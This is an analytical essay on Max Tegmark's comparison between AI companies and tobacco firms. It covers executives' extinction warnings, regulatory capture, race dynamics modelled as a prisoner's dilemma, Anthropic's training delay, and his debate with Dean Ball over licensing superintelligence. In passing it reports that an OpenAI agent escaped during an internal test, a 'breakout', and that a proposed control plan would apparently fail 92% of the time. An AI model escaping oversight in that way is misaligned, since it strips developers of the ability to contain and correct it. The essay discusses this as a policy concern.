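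None of this is conclusive, because every kind of interest in AI was growing and nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received otherwise. The Bletchley agenda is some evidence for the critics' view, but the two concerns seem to have grown together. If the companies did distract the world in 2024, as Tegmark claimed, the effect did not last. In September 2026 he said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

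### Executives who sound the alarm

The main objection to Tegmark's comparison is that tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes kill, while the heads of the leading AI companies say their own product might kill everyone. Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

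Some critics reply that the warnings are a trick to avoid regulation. Tegmark told The Guardian that this was "galaxy-brained", and that it would be "quite 4D chess" for someone like Altman to avoid regulation by telling everybody that the technology could be lights out for them. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are fake, but it weakens his own comparison, because the more sincere the AI executives are, the less they resemble the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953.

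In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the claims that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from nearer harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He first points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, gave much the same result as the earlier one that Tegmark cited. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, Yann LeCun is the only one who isn't worried and the only one who runs an AI company.

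Alexander then shows that some executives held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he publicly worried about an arms race between AI developers. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Lovely quotes a similar warning from Altman, who wrote in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

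Alexander's last argument, which Tegmark also makes, is that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Together the three arguments make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear, but they don't rule out that someone exploits it. A person could have believed in 2013 that AI may kill everyone, and find in 2026 that saying so helps to get a particular law passed or raise money from a particular investor.

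There is also some evidence that executives warn less when warning is bad for business. Lovely noticed that Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction at all. A month later Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go. Lovely allows that they may have changed their minds. But if talk of extinction were good marketing, they should have done more of it when they were raising the most money.

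The big technology firms never took up the warning that AI threatens human existence. When Lovely reviewed their leaders' public statements in late 2024, only Musk had said outright that it did. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. These firms had made more money from the AI boom than any laboratory had, and their leaders' remarks were consistent with that commercial interest.

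Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that comes closer to the tobacco record than anything from Seoul. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. The story is evidence that an executive tried to quiet a warning because of regulation, but not that he believed the warning.

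The division between laboratories that warn and large firms that dismiss is useful but imperfect, because a laboratory's executive can warn the public while its owner or investor lobbies against regulation. Google owns DeepMind, whose head signed the extinction statement, but still opposed the California bill. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

### Two meanings of regulatory capture

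In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law for the companies building the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this regulatory capture. Tegmark uses the term for companies weakening the rules meant to restrain them. Sacks's complaint makes sense only if the term also covers companies asking for strict rules because the rules will hurt their rivals more.

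*Against AI regulatory capture*, a column in The Alpena News (2026), gives a real example of regulatory capture in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too weak a word for AI, since large companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves.

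Tegmark does not mention that the tobacco company Philip Morris supported a bill in the 2000s to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its rivals called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would protect the brand that already led the market. Congress passed it in 2009. So asking for regulation does not by itself make a company different from a tobacco company, though the rules it asks for may still be good.

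Amodei's proposal would also burden Anthropic, which would face the same tests and waiting periods as every other company at the frontier. Makers of small models would mostly avoid these requirements. But a newcomer trying to catch up would need a government's permission to do what Anthropic had already done, and Sacks is right that this could protect the leaders. The effect would depend on details such as who sets the tests and how much they cost.

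Some critics want strict rules and distrust the companies proposing them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Tegmark's position is close to theirs. He wants governments to set the standards, and he could accept that executives are sincere when they warn of extinction without trusting them to draft the law.

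### Where the comparison fits

On 29 September 2026, the same month as the calls to slow down, executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment was "morally binding", left audits to the companies' own boards, and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Tobacco executives made similar promises in 1954. A public warning constrains a company much less than a law does, so lobbying is the better guide to what each company wants.

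By that standard, Tegmark's comparison fits Leading the Future and its donors well. They have tried to override state rules before any equivalent federal standard exists, and to punish a politician who wrote one of those rules. The comparison also fits much of what Meta has done. Meta opposed the California bill and set up its own super PAC, and its chief executive has played down the extinction risk for a decade.

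OpenAI is a more awkward case. Its chief executive signed the extinction statement, but the company opposed the California bill and its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for Leading the Future. This looks more like the tobacco companies' conduct after they had admitted the harm than their conduct in 1954. However, Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI's staff made him take some of it back. Google is roughly similar, since DeepMind's head warned of extinction while the parent company fought a safety bill.

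Anthropic fits the comparison with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies worst, because it warns of extinction and has paid for a campaign in favour of regulation, though it also belongs to a data centre trade group that lobbies the White House. People who distrust it have to accuse it of wanting too much regulation, or of building the thing it warns about. Tegmark's account of lobbying doesn't explain why a company would build something it says could cause extinction.

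## Why well-meaning people take part, and what Tegmark wants done

Tegmark thinks most people in the AI industry mean well but that companies do dangerous things anyway. "I'm not faulting any individuals here," he told Wiblin and Harris in 2022, mentioning his friends at big technology companies and a former head of BP whom he liked. He treats a large corporation as an agent that is more capable than any one person inside it and able to override all of them.

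### The tobacco chief executive

Tegmark imagines the head of a tobacco company who decides one morning that selling cigarettes is wrong. The company would fire him and hire someone who would keep selling them. Tegmark told this story in 2022 and again in Seoul, where he said that AI executives feel stuck in the same way. In a 2023 Guardian interview, six months after the pause letter, he blamed rivals instead of employers. He felt that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone".

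Pressure from shareholders is different from pressure from rivals. Even a tobacco monopoly would fire a chief executive who stopped selling cigarettes, because its shareholders want profits. Rivals matter when a company could stop if the others stopped too, which is what Tegmark means by a race to the bottom.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard game theory name for this situation, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. The numbers are illustrative and represent whatever the executives care about.

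| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a company gets 4 points for racing and 3 for pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 for racing and 0 for pausing. Racing is better by one point either way, so even two well-meaning, well-informed companies will race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

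Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 points on any company that races. Racing then earns 2 points if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival races, while pausing still earns 3 and 0. Pausing is now better by one point either way, so both companies pause and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would work if it were certain to be imposed. But if the regulator catches only half the companies that race, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1, and the companies have no reason to prefer pausing.

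The result assumes that racing alone is better than pausing together, and that pausing alone is worst of all. The game also has only one round, whereas real companies watch each other for years. A company could offer to pause for as long as its rivals do, and such a deal could hold without a law if everyone could check it and nobody could win a permanent lead. Tegmark expects the first superintelligence to decide the race permanently, which leaves companies little time to build trust.

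The payoff of 4 for racing alone looks odd for an executive who fears extinction, since winning is worthless if the winner's AI kills everyone. An executive who wants to race must believe that the danger is manageable, or at least smaller in their own hands than in a rival's. Amodei believes something like this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had warned that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks worse, but also that staying out might hand the technology to authoritarian powers. He wanted Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

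A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can sincerely build something it says could cause extinction. But every laboratory can think this about itself, and if they all do, they will all race to build it.

Many of the industry's employees describe the trap much as Tegmark does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They have an interest in this explanation because it excuses them and their employers. But they also know the pressure first-hand, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down.

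### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. According to Axios, Altman said the July breakout had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

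These decisions contradict a literal reading of Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and Amodei kept his job. One morning's trading proves little, but the story of the tobacco chief executive would lead one to expect the opposite.

The delay probably set Anthropic back very little, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were five times as high, dangerous capabilities would arrive only about two weeks later.

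The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result is not independent confirmation.

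Anthropic therefore hardly left the race. It showed that a leading company can take a small precaution without serious harm to itself, and perhaps that investors don't mind. Nobody yet knows whether it would pause while a rival overtook it, which is the case Tegmark has in mind. A harder test would be a pause in research as well as training, long enough for the company to lose its lead.

Outsiders would also need some way to check that companies had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns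 companies had made by early September were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### The selection effect

Tegmark's story begins with a tobacco chief executive who changes his mind about smoking, though Tegmark thinks a man with such doubts would usually never have got the job. Tobacco companies don't promote people who think smoking is terrible, so those at the top already sincerely believe what the company needs them to believe. Tegmark calls this a selection effect, and adds that employees come to believe their own company's press releases. A chief executive rarely studies lung cancer himself and relies on colleagues who tell him the product is safe.

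He illustrates the point with a BBC interview in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the broadcaster was biased. As Tegmark tells it, the journalist got annoyed and asked whether Chomsky thought him insincere. Chomsky replied that of course the journalist was sincere, but that he wouldn't have the job if he believed something else.

The selection effect explains executives who dismiss the danger better than it explains those who warn about it. Amodei worried about superintelligence years before he founded Anthropic, and the worry didn't keep him from leading an AI company. Tegmark's idea can be adapted to cover him if companies instead select for the belief that it's better to build AI carefully than to leave it to others. Someone who loses that belief has a reason to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. This extension is plausible, but Tegmark didn't make it in the 2022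 interview, and a theory that can explain both warnings and denials is hard to disprove.

The same reasoning applies to Tegmark's side, since FLI is unlikely to promote somebody who thinks superintelligence is harmless. A campaigner's sincerity is therefore no better evidence of being right than an executive's, and both have to support their claims with something other than good intentions.

### Who pays the researchers

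Academics could correct the companies' beliefs, unless they depend on the companies for money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards received from Big Tech at any point in their careers. They counted 14 companies as Big Tech, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A wider measure also counted anyone who had received graduate or postdoctoral funding from the companies, or had ever worked for them, even as an intern or consultant.

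| Faculty | Grant or award from Big Tech | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| At least one AI ethics paper, 2015–2020 | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The percentages leave out everyone whose funding the Abdallas couldn't determine, which for grants and awards was 118 of the 267 faculty. The published share is 52%, but the share for all faculty would be 29% if none of those 118 had received any and 73% if all of them had. The published figures are probably too high, because a single award listed on a website is enough to count someone as funded, while counting someone as unfunded requires a full CV.

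Professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have a grant than AI professors in general. This suggests that the companies were funding AI research broadly, and gives no sign that they singled out potential critics. The 97% figure includes people whose only tie may have been an internship many years earlier.

Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on the social effects of AI. Of the 17 they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. They acknowledge that four elite universities can't represent all of academia, and they don't claim that Big Tech set out to influence anyone. They think money can steer research without anyone intending it, because academics need grants and learn what funders like.

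None of these numbers shows that anyone reached a biased conclusion. A company may fund people who already agree with it. Mohamed Abdalla would fall within the paper's wider measure because he disclosed an internship at Google, but he wrote a paper attacking the industry's influence. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of otherwise similar funded and unfunded academics, or find out what the funders had asked for.

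Historians of tobacco have both kinds of evidence. Studies found that industry-funded symposiums were of poorer quality than others, and internal papers showed that the lawyers who controlled the industry's research money rejected proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous. The closest evidence the Abdallas found at Big Tech was leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Those documents are better evidence of influence than any of the percentages, though they concern employees and have nothing to do with extinction.

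At Davos in 2026, Tegmark said that a number of his MIT colleagues "have stopped talking much about risks" because they wanted technology companies to renew their grants, according to Digital Watch. A survey of funding would miss this, because a professor who keeps quiet publishes nothing that anyone could check for bias. Tegmark is well placed to notice such silence, but he named nobody and gave no figure, and some of his colleagues may have lost interest or changed their minds. The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are another reason for doubt, since they depend on AI companies for their salaries and still spoke up, though that may be easier alongside a thousand colleagues than alone.

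### Binding safety standards

If competition keeps companies from putting safety first, better executives won't be enough to fix the problem. Tegmark told The Guardian in Seoul that the only way to put safety first is for government to set standards for everybody. These would work like the penalty in the game, because no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying them. He also thinks the standards would produce the pause he wanted in 2023, since companies would have to wait until they could meet them. Even Oren Etzioni, who blames the OpenAI breakout on human error, agrees that companies can't regulate themselves.

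Tegmark's main model for regulating AI is medicine. A drug company runs a clinical trial to measure benefits and side effects, and independent experts with no money at stake decide whether it may sell the drug. The company has to prove its case, so the government needn't list every possible harm in advance. Tegmark estimates that AI companies spend about 1% on safety. He says pharmaceutical companies spend far more because the first one to meet the standard makes the money.

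Tegmark gets the history of his favourite example wrong. At Davos he said that the scandal over the drug thalidomide led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was already decades old and had refused to approve thalidomide, which is why the United States escaped most of the harm. The true history supports his argument better, because it shows a regulator stopping a dangerous product before it went on sale.

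Tegmark's other example is a sandwich shop. On Democracy Now! he imagined that he owned one, and that a health inspector found 18 rats in the kitchen and forbade him to sell sandwiches. If he then said he would instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, or superintelligent robots he couldn't control, the inspector would have to let him. The example illustrates misplaced priorities well, but it leaves out the lawsuits that could follow the release.

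Inspecting products before sale would not be enough to prevent the danger Tegmark fears most. OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test, when there was nothing on sale to inspect. Tegmark seems to recognise this, since he also wants a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. He compares it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. Such rules would have to govern research inside the companies, which is much more intrusive than inspecting finished products.

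### Dean Ball's objections

Tegmark defended these ideas in his debate with Dean Ball on banning superintelligence, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. When Ball said that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to ban it, Tegmark replied that the law needn't define it. The law could instead name unacceptable outcomes, he said, such as overthrowing the government or helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them.

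Ball answered that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check that a plane's parts meet detailed technical standards, which engineers developed through long experience. They don't make the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows the equivalent standards for an AI system that can do almost anything. Ball would rather regulate how people use AI, just as inspectors regulate a restaurant and not its computers, and let courts and experience shape the standards over time.

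Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire. But he thinks it fails when even one mistake is too many, and he asked whom the company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with disasters whose damages exceed what a company can pay, but he doesn't think extinction is likely enough to justify a licensing system.

He also worried about what the regulator would become. He imagined a future model that is safe and useful but puts people out of work. If judges were asked only whether it would take over the world, they would all approve it, but a panel that included trade unions might block it. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

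That requirement would be strict for superintelligence. Tegmark and three students had calculated how often a popular plan for controlling it would fail, and got 92% in their most optimistic scenario. No company could pass his test with that failure rate, so the standard would amount to a ban until somebody found a better method. Ball's objections to a ban therefore still apply. He pointed out that researchers have to build at least parts of a dangerous system to learn whether it's safe. If only an approved group may do so, that group gets a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball fears tyranny most, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely.

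Ball and Tegmark disagreed most about how likely disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. Even a 0.01% risk matters when everyone's life is at stake, because in a world of eight billion it means about 800,000 expected deaths. But the dangers Ball sees in regulation could easily outweigh a risk of that size, though not one anywhere near Tegmark's figure.

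Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that thalidomide's makers wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. This is a strong reply, especially given the selection effect, because the people judging whether a model is safe would be the ones most inclined to believe it is.

### China

American standards would bind American companies, but a Chinese company could carry on. In the game, this would be like penalising only one player. Ball said the United States would lose a lot by slowing down while others did not, and President Trump has made a similar argument.

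Tegmark answers that there are two races. One is for economic and military power, and a country can win it with AI tools that people control. The other is to build superintelligence before anyone can control it, which he calls a "suicide race". He thinks China's leaders will stay out of the second race because they would never let a company build something that could overthrow them. In the debate he repeated a story from Musk, who said he had warned Chinese officials of this in 2023 and that many of them looked unhappy. Tegmark said China brought in its first AI rules within a month, though the timing doesn't prove that Musk influenced them.

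His answer changes the payoffs in the game. If uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, racing alone no longer has a payoff of 4. A country then does better to pause if its rival pauses, and gains nothing by racing if its rival races. But both governments have to believe this. If Chinese leaders think they can control a superintelligence, or that the Americans can, the old dilemma returns. The two races may also be hard to tell apart, because a tool that speeds up AI research helps a country in both.

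On Democracy Now! Tegmark recalled that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made nuclear agreements despite their mutual distrust. But inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, and it's much harder to see what a data centre is computing. Lifland agrees with Tegmark that a deal is needed but is less confident of getting one. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and he has a fallback plan in case China insists on racing.

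### What Tegmark does not claim

Tegmark says he isn't accusing individuals of being evil. He told Wiblin that people who work for tobacco companies or ExxonMobil are good people too. That is generous to some of their executives, given what courts and historians have found about them. But his argument depends only on the system producing the same result even when the people in it are decent.

He is just as explicit that AI is already doing harm. At Davos he spoke about Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after what Tegmark described as six months of grooming by a chatbot. He wants the same standards to cover both cases like this and the risk of extinction.

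Tegmark doesn't seem to want the world to give up AI as it might give up cigarettes. This is partly an inference, because he doesn't say so in these interviews when he brings up tobacco. But he told Ball that he wanted to go "full steam ahead" with AI tools, and he praised self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He would hold back superintelligence, and said that building it safely in 20 years would be much better than rushing to build it in three.
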